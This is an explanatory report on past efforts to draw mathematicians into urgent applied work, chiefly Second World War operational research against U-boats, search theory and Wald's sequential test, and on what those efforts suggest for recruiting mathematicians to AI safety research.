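# Moving mathematicians to urgent applied problems: past efforts and their lessons for AI safety

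## How mathematicians choose problems, and how to judge an attempt to redirect them

Research mathematicians mostly work on questions that they or their colleagues have thought up. Now and then a government, a funder or a group of worried scientists tries to get them to work on something else, usually because of an emergency such as the Second World War or the 2020 pandemic. Since 2026 the field of AI safety, which tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, has had institutes, grants and published problem lists meant to draw mathematicians in.

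Some earlier attempts changed how navies, factories or computer networks operated, while others produced theory that the people with the original problem never used. The difference is partly due to how mathematicians usually choose problems and what their colleagues reward.

### Choosing a problem and earning credit

Guth (2026) writes in *What math means to me* that "each mathematician gets to choose what to work on". Scientists in neighbouring subjects have less choice. Von Neumann (1947) observed in *The Mathematician* that the problems of theoretical physics come largely from outside it. An experiment contradicts the theory, and somebody has to resolve the contradiction. A mathematician who runs into a hard problem is "essentially free to take it or leave it". Von Neumann thought that mathematicians select problems, and recognise success, by mainly aesthetic criteria. They like a question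 that is easy to state and resists every attempt to solve it, until a surprising twist makes part of it easy. He conceded that he could not prove this.

Interviews suggest a more social process. For *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, Misfeldt and Johansen (2015) interviewed 13 pure mathematicians, all tenured men. When asked about funding, management, colleagues and possible applications, most said these hardly mattered. The only outside influence that came up in every interview was what other mathematicians find interesting. One man's supervisor had warned him that nobody bothers to understand a result that interests nobody, "so you might as well not have done it". Another had trouble publishing a result and shelved the whole line of research, although he and his collaborator liked it very much.

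The interviewees also wanted challenging problems that they could solve within a reasonable time. If a problem turns out to be trivial, one of them said, "then it is nothing". New problems usually grew out of old ones, and people stayed with a problem for years, often while working on several others. The study included only thirteen interviews, and it left out applied mathematicians and anyone without a secure job. It also relies on mathematicians' own accounts of what motivates them. One interviewee reckoned that if he followed the interests of his peers, funding would follow too, which suggests that money might influence his choices without his noticing.

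Mathematicians reward their peers above all for proof. In 2026, a working group of mathematicians and scholars of mathematics set out the profession's values in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration describes results as belonging to specific authors, who take the credit and answer for the correctness, and says that mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of "depth, difficulty, and significance". Anyone competent can in principle check a proof, but referees, hiring committees and prize juries have to judge depth, which is roughly how much a result explains or connects. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematicians often believe they do this objectively, by adding up the correct mathematics a person has produced, and calls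 the belief an illusion.

Mathematicians gain much more status from proving theorems than from other kinds of work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, writes that definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He is exaggerating on purpose, but he has an example from his own career. He considers the definitions in one unpublished manuscript his most innovative work, but his standing rose when he used one of them to settle a known conjecture.

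Credit of this kind can draw mathematicians into a field or drive them away. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) recalls that his first subject, the theory of foliations, was crowded and fashionable when he entered it as a graduate student in the 1970s. He quickly proved a string of major theorems, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Most people left, although approachable questions remained and Thurston did not believe the subject was exhausted. He thought the field emptied because his papers were hard for outsiders to read and because newcomers saw too few theorems left to put their names to.

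The same pressure affects individual mathematicians at the top of the field. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told Quanta Magazine (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026) that he gave up small projects he enjoyed during his last years of eligibility for the medal. He spent the time on work he thought the judges would value, including several months of dense calculation he had been avoiding.

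### Why an urgent problem fits badly

People with an urgent problem know that something is going wrong, but they seldom know what their mathematical question is. Somebody must find the part of the problem that mathematics can address and state it precisely, and this work produces no theorem.

One way around the difficulty is to have a few people translate problems for everyone else. *Mathematics and War* (Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup, 2003) describes a chain of such translators. German mathematicians planned it in 1944, too late for it to work, and it later operated at a research centre in Wisconsin. A core group of skilled mathematicians learned the military's problems at first hand and picked those that looked tractable. They passed a first translation to well-connected senior colleagues, who divided it into questions that other mathematicians might take up for their own sake, perhaps without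 knowing where the questions came from. The answers then went back up the chain. The arrangement is attractive because it leaves the ordinary incentives alone, but the person who proves a theorem may never learn whether it helped.

Urgent problems also have deadlines. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup write that in wartime a fairly good answer now is more useful than an excellent one two years after defeat. A mathematician who is used to working on a problem for a decade and publishing only complete proofs has to unlearn both habits.

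An emergency also requires mathematicians to start from the problem rather than from their preferred methods. *How do I choose research problems to work on?* (2024) reports a distinction made by the control theorist Bassam Bamieh between researchers who start with an important problem and try different methods on it, and researchers who start with favourite tools and look for uses for them. Several of the mathematicians whom Misfeldt and Johansen interviewed seem to belong to the second group; one had relied on the same main tool since his doctorate. A navy or a hospital needs someone who will switch methods if the usual one doesn't suit the problem.

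The mathematics that suits an urgent problem may be elementary. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb would need little enough uranium to be a practical weapon, which Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup call a back-of-an-envelope discovery. Few calculations have had larger consequences, and its importance did not depend on mathematical depth. Much other war work was also useful but unglamorous, and the people who did it often thought little of it afterwards. When the logician J. Barkley Rosser surveyed mathematicians about their war years, he summarized one reaction as "I did not write one line that was publishable". Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup reply that the work still depended on mathematical training and ingenuity. That seems right, but hiring committees in 1946 could not have read this work in journals.

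### Redirection, client, feedback and detached formalism

A *redirection* is a deliberate effort by a state, funder or community to get mathematicians to work on a practical problem they would not otherwise have chosen. For example, if a town's buses keep arriving in clumps, the council might offer the local university money to study the problem, and two specialists in probability might take it up instead of continuing with more abstract work.

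The bus company is the *client*, the body that has the practical problem and can act on an answer. The council may be paying, but only the company can change the timetable. *Feedback* is evidence from outside the mathematics that shows whether a result works, in this case the waiting times at the stops once the new timetable is running.

Ten years later, the two mathematicians and their former students are writing about buses that run forever along an infinite road. Other probability specialists referee and admire these papers, but nobody at the bus company has opened one. The work has become *detached formalism*, mathematics that began with a practical problem but is now judged only by other theorists and no longer affects that problem.

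An early case from ballistics comes close to detached formalism. Niccolò Tartaglia, with gunnery in mind, described the path of a cannonball using straight lines and circular arcs. Galileo replaced these with a parabola, but Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup point out that by then the theory belonged to a philosophical discussion of motion. As Galileo himself said, air resistance made the theory of little use for firing guns. Describing mathematics as detached formalism is not a criticism of its quality, and Galileo's parabola was not a failure.

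Von Neumann warned that a mathematical subject far from its practical source may follow the line of least resistance and split into "a multitude of insignificant branches". He thought that neighbouring subjects with closer ties to experience could prevent this, as could people of exceptional taste. Once the decline had set in, the only remedy he knew was to go back to the source for new ideas. He also noted that mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with no application in view. Both turned out to be very useful in physics, but one took a decade and the other a century, which would be too late for a client with an emergency.

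### Three questions and two cautions

The most demanding test of a redirection is whether the work changed a decision or a system in use. The client has to have done something differently because of the mathematics. Papers, conferences and enthusiastic participants are not enough to show this. Feedback matters as well, because the change may have been for the worse.

One way to judge an effort is by whether it outlasted the emergency, although an effort may also stop because it has solved the problem. The two world wars differ sharply in this respect. During the First World War, the French mathematician Émile Picard feared that the young would want only applied mathematics in future. But according to Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup, mainstream mathematics soon returned to its pre-war ways, with aerodynamics surviving as one current among others. After 1945 many mathematicians also left military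 research quickly, but the Cold War had begun and the organisations stayed.

Another question is whether the theory stayed connected to the problem. An effort can last a long time and still lose that connection. Detached formalism usually develops this way, as the posts, journals and students remain while the client gradually stops being involved.

The evidence on all three questions is skewed, because people remember successes better than failures. Alan Turing's war work is famous, but hardly anyone remembers the mathematics committee of the US National Research Council in the First World War, which Abrams describes in *“My Dear Sir” and “My Dear George”*. In July 1917 the eminent mathematician Eliakim Hastings Moore reported that the committee, as a body, had not yet learned of any opportunity to help, and he filled out the letter with what individual members were doing. Rosser's questionnaire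 suggests that useful work is also forgotten when nobody could publish it, so the record favors successes that produced theorems.

Most cases also lack a comparison group. Nobody can directly measure what the Second World War did to American mathematics, because nobody can observe the United States of the 1940s without the war. The usual story is that American applied mathematics became an academic discipline only after the war and because of it, with European émigrés playing a major role. Parshall (2022), in *The American Mathematical Society and Applied Mathematics*, calls this story "not wrong" but incomplete, because work within the society had already laid the foundation. Historians disagree even more about the First World War, and have drawn opposite conclusions about its effect on mathematics, as Aubin and Goldstein (2013) note in *Placing World War I in the History of Mathematics*.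 Where the Second World War's influence is clearest, it may mainly have sped up work that had already begun. Computers and jet engines were both in development before 1939, and Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup think that unlimited military money saved what might have been decades.

### AI alignment and the wartime precedent

*AI alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing systems, but a *theory-heavy agenda* is an alignment research programme whose main outputs are definitions, theorems and formal models. The best-known example is *agent foundations*, the search for a mathematical account of goals, beliefs and decisions for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard decision theory treats the agent as separate from the world. That assumption fails for a program that can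 inspect and rewrite its own workings, and researchers in agent foundations are trying to develop a theory that covers such programs.

Recruiters for AI safety now invoke the Second World War. Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who writes online as alkjash, published a set of questions and answers for colleagues in 2026. He addresses whether it makes sense for many people to work on AI safety if it is a single problem, and replies that it is a sprawling network of problems that concerns everyone, as the war did. He says mathematicians made essential contributions during the war to the atomic bomb, cryptography, ballistics, operations research (the scientific study of how to use existing forces and equipment) and game theory, and he expects an even broader range of work this time. Other recruiters include Lionel Levine, whose *Math for AI Safety* (2026) sorts open problems by mathematical field, and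 the Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

The appeal comes as the traditional rewards for mathematicians look less secure. In a single month of 2026, AI systems produced work on four of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). A young mathematician quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) writes that large language models "break our old incentive system". The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) presents the alarm as a chance to recruit, because colleagues who used to respond to warnings about AI with stares now also ask what they should do. Tsimerman has already shifted his research towards AI safety, where he hopes mathematicians can prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways.

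The examples He lists are all successes, and the caution about memory applies to them in full. The list also omits two differences between the wartime work and AI safety. In 1942 mathematicians didn't need to be persuaded that the war was real, whereas *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* calls predictions of imminent doom from AI irresponsible. The wartime mathematicians also had clients who could report back within weeks or months. AI companies could be clients for alignment theory, but some of that theory concerns systems that nobody has built, so nobody can yet report how well it works.

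He also tells reluctant mathematicians, who may suspect that AI research is all ugly linear algebra, that parts of alignment research are as beautiful as anything he has met in pure mathematics. His main example is agent foundations. Judging by the interviews and by von Neumann, this argument may well recruit more mathematicians than the one about the war. It also appeals to the aesthetic taste that, in von Neumann's account, carries a subject away from its empirical source.

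## Operational research against the U-boats, 1941 to 1945

In 1941 German submarines, or U-boats, sank about 2.2 million tons of shipping, and 35 U-boats were lost, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Of the wartime examples that He lists for his colleagues, operational research had the most obvious clients. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, and Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that patrolled the sea, could both order a change of tactics and then count the sinkings.

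### Scientists in the operations room

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941 and soon had an operational research section there. That September he explained his methods to senior Admiralty staff. The talk became a memorandum, and according to the catalogue entry for the Royal Society's copy of *Scientists at the Operational Level*, it led to his appointment as the Admiralty's chief adviser from December.

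Blackett wanted scientists to study the signals, track charts and combat reports from an operations room. The services could not send such secret papers to outside laboratories, so the scientists had to work in or near the room. They would take, say, six months of air attacks on U-boats, measure the results, try to explain them, and then consider changes in tactics. He thought measuring the results was valuable on its own, because staffs often did not know what their forces were achieving. He also thought numbers would help the services avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

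One of Blackett's examples shows why he wanted trained people for this work. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. If the department is right and crews use the two weapons equally often, each success has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to A, and A will have two or fewer of the first six about 18 per cent of the time. An officer who withdrew A on this evidence could easily be making a mistake. The mathematics is elementary, and Blackett's memorandum gives only the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of x hits, when the average is m, is e^(−m) m^x / x!.

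The Air Ministry credits Blackett's paper with inspiring the US Navy to set up a similar group. In the spring of 1942 Captain Wilder Baker, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's new antisubmarine unit, recruited Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Morse's team became the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, or ASWORG. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs 2017), a history of the organisation that grew out of the group, describes its first weeks. The Navy showed the analysts a roomful of reports on failed hunts. They glanced at a handful and asked for a week to think up a theory, but the reports proved too haphazard to test it. Morse insisted on sending civilians to the bases to collect better data, and Baker eventually gave way.

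The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) says that field work took up more than a third of the group's effort over 43 months. Analysts in New York and Miami worked closely with the operations officer, read detailed records and helped to plan new operations. One analyst went on a submarine war patrol. Morse limited field postings to six months, and analysts returned to Washington knowing what field reports were likely to leave out.

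Newcomers could teach antisubmarine crews because, according to Morse, whom HistoryNet quotes, there were no experienced crews. A fighter pilot might learn by fighting, but a man on antisubmarine patrol was lucky to attack one U-boat in the whole war. Only somebody who compared everyone's attacks could find out what worked.

The groups were small and drew on several disciplines. One of Blackett's recruits at Coastal Command counted four mathematicians among seventeen scientists, according to HistoryNet, and twice as many physiologists and biologists. The Coastal Command section never had more than about 25 members. H. Larnder, who later ran it, wrote in 1943 that it had the court jester's privilege of telling the command things that nobody else could. A report could normally leave the command only with a covering letter from the air staff, and Larnder thought the section should reckon that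 it had failed if the letter did not support the findings. These analysts therefore had to convince an air marshal, whereas the mathematicians interviewed in the previous section of this report wrote for other mathematicians.

### The depth of an explosion

Coastal Command's first antisubmarine bombs were feeble. *Aircraft versus submarine* (Körner, 2014) describes an aircraft hitting a British submarine, HMS *Snapper*, squarely at the base of the conning tower and breaking only four light bulbs. Depth charges, which explode under water, were only slightly better. E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, analysed the attacks up to August 1941 and found that only about 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat and another 2.5 per cent had probably done so.

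Crews usually set the charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet, or one second after impact. The deeper settings suited a U-boat that had dived some time before, but by then it could have moved in any direction and the crew had little chance of hitting it. Williams found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. He estimated that such a boat was about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. A 250-pound charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so an explosion at 100 feet did little to a boat on the surface.

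The remedy also needed new hardware. According to the Air Ministry, a firing device that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. Williams's section also pressed for a stronger explosive. The chance that part of a U-boat falls within a charge's lethal radius grows as the cube of that radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would make an attack nearly 75 per cent more deadly. But the Admiralty allocated explosives and gave torpedoes priority. Charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful mixture, reached Coastal Command in April 1942.

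The American group worked on the same problem. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, describe a year of argument between advocates of deep and shallow settings, with 50 feet as the compromise. A numerical analysis then predicted that changing to 25 feet would at least triple the chance of success. The authorities adopted that setting and told pilots not to attack a U-boat that had been under for more than half a minute. Within a few months attacks were more than twice as effective. Boroughs gives the improvement as fivefold, but the lower figure seems safer, since Morse and Kimball had led the work and had no reason to play it down.

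Others had seen the point before Williams. A paper of December 1939, apparently from an analysis section attached to an armament group, stressed that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked. The air staff knew it too, yet the settings stayed too deep. Williams had better statistics and a place inside the command, and his section could keep pressing until somebody acted. These advantages may have mattered more than the originality of the idea.

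Feedback also corrected the crews' reports. In late 1942 the air staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the section wanted more small ones. Photographs of attacks showed that aim was the larger problem. Crews claimed errors of about 20 yards along the line of flight, but the photographs showed 50 to 60. On average they dropped their charges some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because they followed instructions to allow for the U-boat's forward movement and allowed too much. The section recommended spacing the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, which it calculated would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943.

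The analysts also made mistakes. They spent much effort on a low-level bombsight that failed, and in 1941 they were pessimistic about the only one that later succeeded.

### The size of a convoy

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships, and planners had to decide how large each convoy should be. Morse and Kimball studied U-boat attacks in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942 and found that the number of ships lost in an attack did not depend on the size of the convoy, although the largest convoys they studied had roughly three times as many ships as the smallest.

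The Allies cared about the share of ships that got across, and large convoys improved it. If an attack sinks three ships whatever the convoy's size, a convoy of 40 loses 7.5 per cent and a convoy of 80 loses 3.75 per cent. Counting only the ships sunk would miss this benefit. Morse and Kimball thought that choosing the right measure was most of the solution here, as it often was in their work.

Geometry gives a reason to expect large convoys to be safer. If ships keep the same spacing, the area of a convoy grows in proportion to their number. Escorts guard its edge, and the perimeter of a given shape grows only as the square root of its area. A convoy of 80 ships therefore has √2, or about 1.41, times the perimeter of a convoy of 40, while two separate convoys of 40 have twice the perimeter. If the navy merges the two and keeps all the escorts, each escort has about 30 per cent less edge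 to guard.

Morse and Kimball's data suggest that extra escorts were very valuable. When a pack of n U-boats attacked a convoy with c escorts, the number of merchant ships lost was roughly proportional to n/c, and the number of U-boats sunk to nc. The number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship lost was therefore roughly proportional to c². On this rule, merging two convoys and their escorts would quadruple that ratio. The rule is crude, because convoys with many escorts also tended to meet packs of a different size, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and because the inverse relation between losses and escorts did not hold for a single escort.

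The authorities did enlarge the convoys. Morse and Kimball write that the gain was much greater than predicted, because attacks on North Atlantic convoys stopped being worthwhile and the U-boats went elsewhere.

Accounts differ on who first raised the question of convoy size. Morse and Kimball say that the authority controlling convoys requested the study. Blackett recalled that the operational research groups found the vital problems themselves in most of the important cases, and the historian Stephen Budiansky applies this remark to convoy size, according to a discussion published by the Naval Submarine League. Both accounts may be right, because analysts worked on each side of the Atlantic. The British had noticed from their data that losses did not depend on convoy size, but at first they had little theory to explain it.

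### Koopman and random search

The American group's most mathematical work was on search. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the subject to Bernard Koopman, a Columbia University mathematician, and his colleagues in ASWORG. They wanted to know how likely an aircraft was to find a U-boat in a given stretch of sea.

Suppose a U-boat is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A, and an aircraft flies at random at speed v for a time T. Its *sweep width*, W, is the width of the strip it effectively searches. If the crew spotted every U-boat within a range R and none beyond it, W would be 2R. Real crews miss some, so W has to be estimated from data.

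The aircraft sweeps an area WvT. If it never covered the same water twice, and saw everything within the strip, its chance of success would be WvT/A. But a random path crosses itself. Divide the flight into k short legs, each with a chance WvT/(kA) of finding the U-boat. If the legs are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − WvT/(kA))^k. As the legs become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−WvT/A), so the chance of at least one detection is

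p = 1 − exp(−WvT/A).

If an aircraft with a sweep width of 5 nautical miles flies at random for 5 hours at 120 knots over an area of 6,000 square nautical miles, WvT is 3,000 and the chance of detection, p, is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. A perfectly orderly search of the same length would have a chance of 0.5. Ten hours of random flying raise p only to 0.63, whereas ten orderly hours would cover the whole area. A commander can therefore use the formula to estimate roughly how much a good flight plan improves the chance of detection, and how quickly the benefit of further random flying declines.

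Williams used much the same quantities in Britain in 1942. He treated the number of sightings as the density of surfaced U-boats multiplied by the area the aircraft had swept, so he could calculate the efficiency of the search from the sightings. Morse and Kimball tracked this efficiency month by month in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to and from French ports. A commander could use the figure to see when a device had stopped being effective. Early in 1942 each aircraft effectively swept about 300 square miles an hour, a tenth of the theoretical maximum. In late summer the figure fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, because the Germans had fitted receivers that warned of approaching radar. It recovered in 1943 when the British introduced radar on a shorter wavelength, and fell again once the Germans had receivers for that too.

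The same reasoning showed where a poor detector might be useful. Aircraft could carry a magnetic instrument that detected submerged submarines, but only within perhaps 100 yards. It was almost worthless in the open Atlantic. But A was small across the Straits of Gibraltar, and U-boats had to pass through them. A patrol there with the instrument led to two sinkings in its first two months and a third soon afterwards.

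Koopman wrote up the theory in *Search and Screening*, which stayed secret for more than a decade after the war. He published some of the material openly in *The Theory of Search* in the 1950s, ending with Koopman (1957). *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* records that American search-and-rescue guidance later adopted the theory, and the U.S. Coast Guard's own *The Theory of Search* still has a section on random search. This is as good an example as any of wartime mathematics that stayed useful after the emergency for much the same problem, since rescuers also have to find a small object in a large sea.

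### How much credit the analysts deserve

The Air Ministry reports that attacks on visible U-boats were lethal 2 or 3 per cent of the time in 1941 and about 40 per cent in 1944. But the shallow setting and Torpex arrived within a few months of each other, and crews later had better bombsights and more training. The section claimed only a share of the credit, and no comparison in the surviving figures separates that share from the effects of the other changes.

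Radar may have mattered more than any change in tactics. In the Bay of Biscay, German radar warning receivers cut search efficiency by a factor of about five, a larger effect than the doubling that Morse and Kimball claim for the new depth setting. Longer-range aircraft and more escorts reached the Atlantic in the same period as larger convoys. The Air Ministry attributes the German withdrawal of May 1943 mainly to air power and partly to more escorts, while Morse and Kimball stress convoy size. Both explanations are plausible, but each comes from people close to the work they praise.

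It is harder to judge how much decrypted signals contributed. In a 1963 publication, the Air Ministry mentions that intercepted radio messages helped to show which convoys were under threat, and that the Admiralty could estimate how many U-boats were crossing the Bay of Biscay. The British government was still keeping the breaking of the German Enigma cipher secret, so this account probably understates the codebreakers' contribution. Some of the analysts' own estimates may have depended on the codebreakers' work.

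Mathematicians did not do most of this work. Blackett, Williams and Morse were physicists, and Morse's co-author George Kimball was a chemist. Morse and Kimball wanted people who were curious about unfamiliar problems and could explain a result to an officer. They thought the right outlook was somewhat less common among mathematicians than among physicists and biologists, with some brilliant exceptions. The American group had a section for general theory, with about five members in 1945, which helped colleagues with difficult mathematics and wrote most of *Search and Screening*. The United States recruited mathematicians to work as mathematicians mainly through a separate body, the Applied Mathematics Panel.

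Morse and Kimball insisted that the analyst needed a client with authority, and warned that without an administrator in charge of real operations the work "becomes an empty exercise". The convoy report would have had no effect if it had gone to someone without that authority. Operations research later became an academic discipline in which many people worked without such a client.

### The dispute over bombing cities

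Access to a commander gave Blackett much less influence over how the government divided its aircraft between commands. In 1942 the same long-range aircraft could bomb Germany or protect ships. Lord Cherwell, who was Winston Churchill's personal adviser and had his own statistical section, argued for concentrated bombing of German cities. Blackett thought that Cherwell had greatly overestimated the damage this would do and that more of the aircraft should go to the war at sea. His papers on bombing policy in the Centre for Scientific Archives' *Blackett Patrick Maynard Stuart* (2024) begin in 1941. Churchill's government went ahead with the bombing.

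Coastal Command's analysts had strong evidence for their side of the argument. In the convoy battles from August 1942 to May 1943, they counted 75 ships lost in 43 days without air cover and 24 in 38 days with it, though the U-boat packs were of similar size. They estimated that each aircraft saved an average of 16 ships in its lifetime. The two sets of days may have differed in other ways, such as distance from land or weather, but the gap in losses is large.

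The argument returned in March 1943 over patrols in the Bay of Biscay, which critics saw as a diversion from bombing. Williams predicted that the patrols would be decisive. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, by then head of Coastal Command, decided to strengthen them without reducing convoy cover or the bombing of Germany. Between May and early August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats. The U-boats then went back to crossing the bay submerged by day, and in the next three months 162 crossed and three were lost.

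The Air Ministry considers that the summer's results fully justified the section. That judgment is generous, given how quickly the Germans adapted. The section was also not neutral. In a 1943 memorandum, Larnder called serving the interests of one's own command an "absolute and paramount duty", and Coastal Command wanted the aircraft.

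## The American Applied Mathematics Panel, 1942 to 1945

Blackett's analysts worked beside the officers they advised. In the United States, many mathematicians stayed at their universities during the war, and a committee called the Applied Mathematics Panel sent them problems.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, wanted scientists to have some independence from the military. He launched the National Defense Research Committee in 1940 and the more powerful Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941. Both hired civilian scientists by contract so that the services could not give them orders, and the committee could start projects that no service had requested. The founders were engineers, chemists and physicists, and neither body had a section for mathematics until the end of 1942 (Kjeldsen 2003, *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World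 War II*). Warren Weaver, a former mathematics professor who directed the natural sciences programme at the Rockefeller Foundation, headed the new Applied Mathematics Panel. He had already been running Bush's research on fire control, the aiming and timing of guns.

### How the panel found and passed on problems

Officers and other divisions of Bush's organisation brought problems to the panel. Weaver and his colleagues decided whether mathematics could help and passed promising problems to groups under contract at Columbia, Princeton, New York University and elsewhere. Hassler Whitney of Harvard, one of the country's leading topologists, joined a group at Columbia and worked on aiming weapons from aircraft. McCleary (2020) considers this typical of the panel's work.

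The historian William Thomas writes in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* that the panel chose projects by what they could contribute to the war, given the time, data and people available, and not by their elegance. In one conversation, Edwin Paxson, a mathematician advising an air base in Florida, scolded Weaver for neglecting a gunsight. Paxson said that analysts in the field handled problems that could not wait and laboratories handled long-range development, but many "stop-gap problems" lay between the two. Weaver replied that the panel's leaders had been preaching the same thing for a year or more. He later hired Paxson.

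Weaver also looked for problems himself. He admired a mathematical theory of air combat by L. B. C. Cunningham, a British ballistics instructor, and praised it so persistently to American officers that they suggested he have somebody simplify it. In the summer of 1942 he recruited statisticians for the job, and they became the Statistical Research Group at Columbia.

The group began by comparing eight .50-calibre machine guns with four 20-millimetre cannon on a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. Nobody knew how vulnerable the bomber was, so the statisticians asked experienced officers for a range of estimates that almost certainly included the true value. The machine guns were better under four of five assumptions about vulnerability, and the cannon had a 20 per cent advantage under the fifth. Weaver admitted that this did not settle the matter, but the services now knew that measuring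 the bomber's vulnerability would.

The group went on to carry out hundreds of studies, on subjects from artillery fuzes to food storage. About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates of Hunter and Vassar colleges, did the computing.

Operational research in Britain had developed partly to bring the people who developed equipment closer to the people who used it, but Bush's contracts kept the two groups apart. Kjeldsen, following the historian Eric Rau, writes that Bush resisted bringing operational research into his organisation until October 1943. Weaver disagreed, and the panel trained mathematicians to join the groups that the services were setting up. Mina Rees, a mathematician and Weaver's assistant, later wrote that half of Philip Morse's antisubmarine analysts were mathematicians. Many mathematicians therefore worked close to a military command, though not as the panel's contractors.

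The panel's work on the B-29 bomber shows how being outside the Air Forces' staff could limit its influence. The Army Air Forces had rushed the aircraft into production without settled tactics for using it. Weaver wanted a single combined study, and the panel arranged flight tests in New Mexico and experiments in California with model bombers that had lights in place of guns. A group at Princeton was to combine the results into a general analysis of bombing. The Air Forces' leaders wanted the flight tests and eventually accepted the model experiments, but Weaver wrote at the end of the war that they were "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the Princeton work. He may have been right that the separate tests made little sense without it. However, the Air Forces had not asked for a general analysis, and Weaver had no post on their staff from which to keep arguing for one.

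### From wasteful ordnance tests to Wald's sequential test

The panel's best-known success began with a complaint about ordnance tests. The usual method was to fix the number of rounds in advance and fire them all. Captain Schuyler, a naval officer, told W. Allen Wallis, who directed research at the Statistical Research Group, that this was wasteful, according to a memoir by the economist Milton Friedman that QuantEcon, an online economics course, quotes. An experienced officer could often tell after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that a new shell was much worse than the old one or much better than anybody had hoped. Factory inspectors were already cutting tests short when the result looked obvious. The Navy wanted to know whether this was legitimate and, if so, what rule inspectors should follow.

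Wallis and Friedman, who had joined the group in 1943, thought a test with no fixed sample size might beat the standard ones. They made some progress, but Wallis doubted he could handle the mathematics. The Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollection of a walk during which they decided to give the idea to somebody better qualified. Friedman said neither of them was likely to hit on anything so big again. They also knew they could not expect much credit for it and might get none.

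They took the idea to Abraham Wald, a refugee from Austria whose time was so valuable that they needed permission to see him. Wald was unenthusiastic. The next day he called to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that such tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

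Suppose the Navy wants to accept batches of shells in which 5 per cent are defective and reject batches in which 15 per cent are. It must also decide what risks of error to tolerate, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left to the investigator. Here it will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good batch and a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad one.

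The inspector tests one shell at a time and keeps a running total. A defective shell is three times as likely in a bad lot as in a good one (0.15/0.05), so the inspector adds the natural logarithm of 3 (1.099) for each defect. A sound shell is slightly less likely in a bad lot (0.85/0.95), so the inspector adds the logarithm of that ratio (−0.111) for each sound shell. The total is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the whole record if the lot is bad divided by its probability if the lot is good.

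The inspector rejects the lot if the total reaches +2.944, accepts it if the total reaches −2.944, and otherwise tests another shell. The number 2.944 is the natural logarithm of 19, which is 0.95/0.05. Every sequence of results that leads to rejection is at least 19 times as probable for a bad lot as for a good one. If the test rejects 95 per cent of bad lots, it can therefore reject at most 95/19, or 5 per cent, of good ones. By the same argument, if it accepts 95 per cent of good lots, it can accept at most 5 per cent of bad ones.

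If the first three shells are defective, the total reaches 3.296 and the inspector rejects the lot. If the first 27 are sound, the total falls to about −3.003 and the inspector accepts it. Each defect found along the way raises the number of sound shells needed for acceptance by about ten.

An ordinary test with the same two risks needs 93 shells and rejects the lot if nine or more are defective. In Wald's test, the total for a good lot falls by about 0.0507 per shell on average. When the test stops, the average total is about 0.95 × (−2.944) + 0.05 × 2.944, or −2.65, so the test takes about 2.65 / 0.0507, or 52, shells on average. The same calculation for a bad lot gives about 38. The true averages are a little higher because the total usually steps past the limit, but Wald's test still saves roughly half the shells.

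Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whether the lot is good or bad. The saving is smaller when a lot's quality falls between the two chosen rates, and an inspector may sometimes have to test more than 93 shells. Sequential testing is impractical where analysing each result takes much longer than collecting it, as in some social surveys.

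Wald's test had precursors. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig had worked since 1929 on inspection schemes that took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. In 1943 Bartky extended this to many stages, with a procedure very close to a special case of Wald's. A factory that already used two-stage sampling would therefore have gained less from Wald's test than the comparison with 93 shells suggests.

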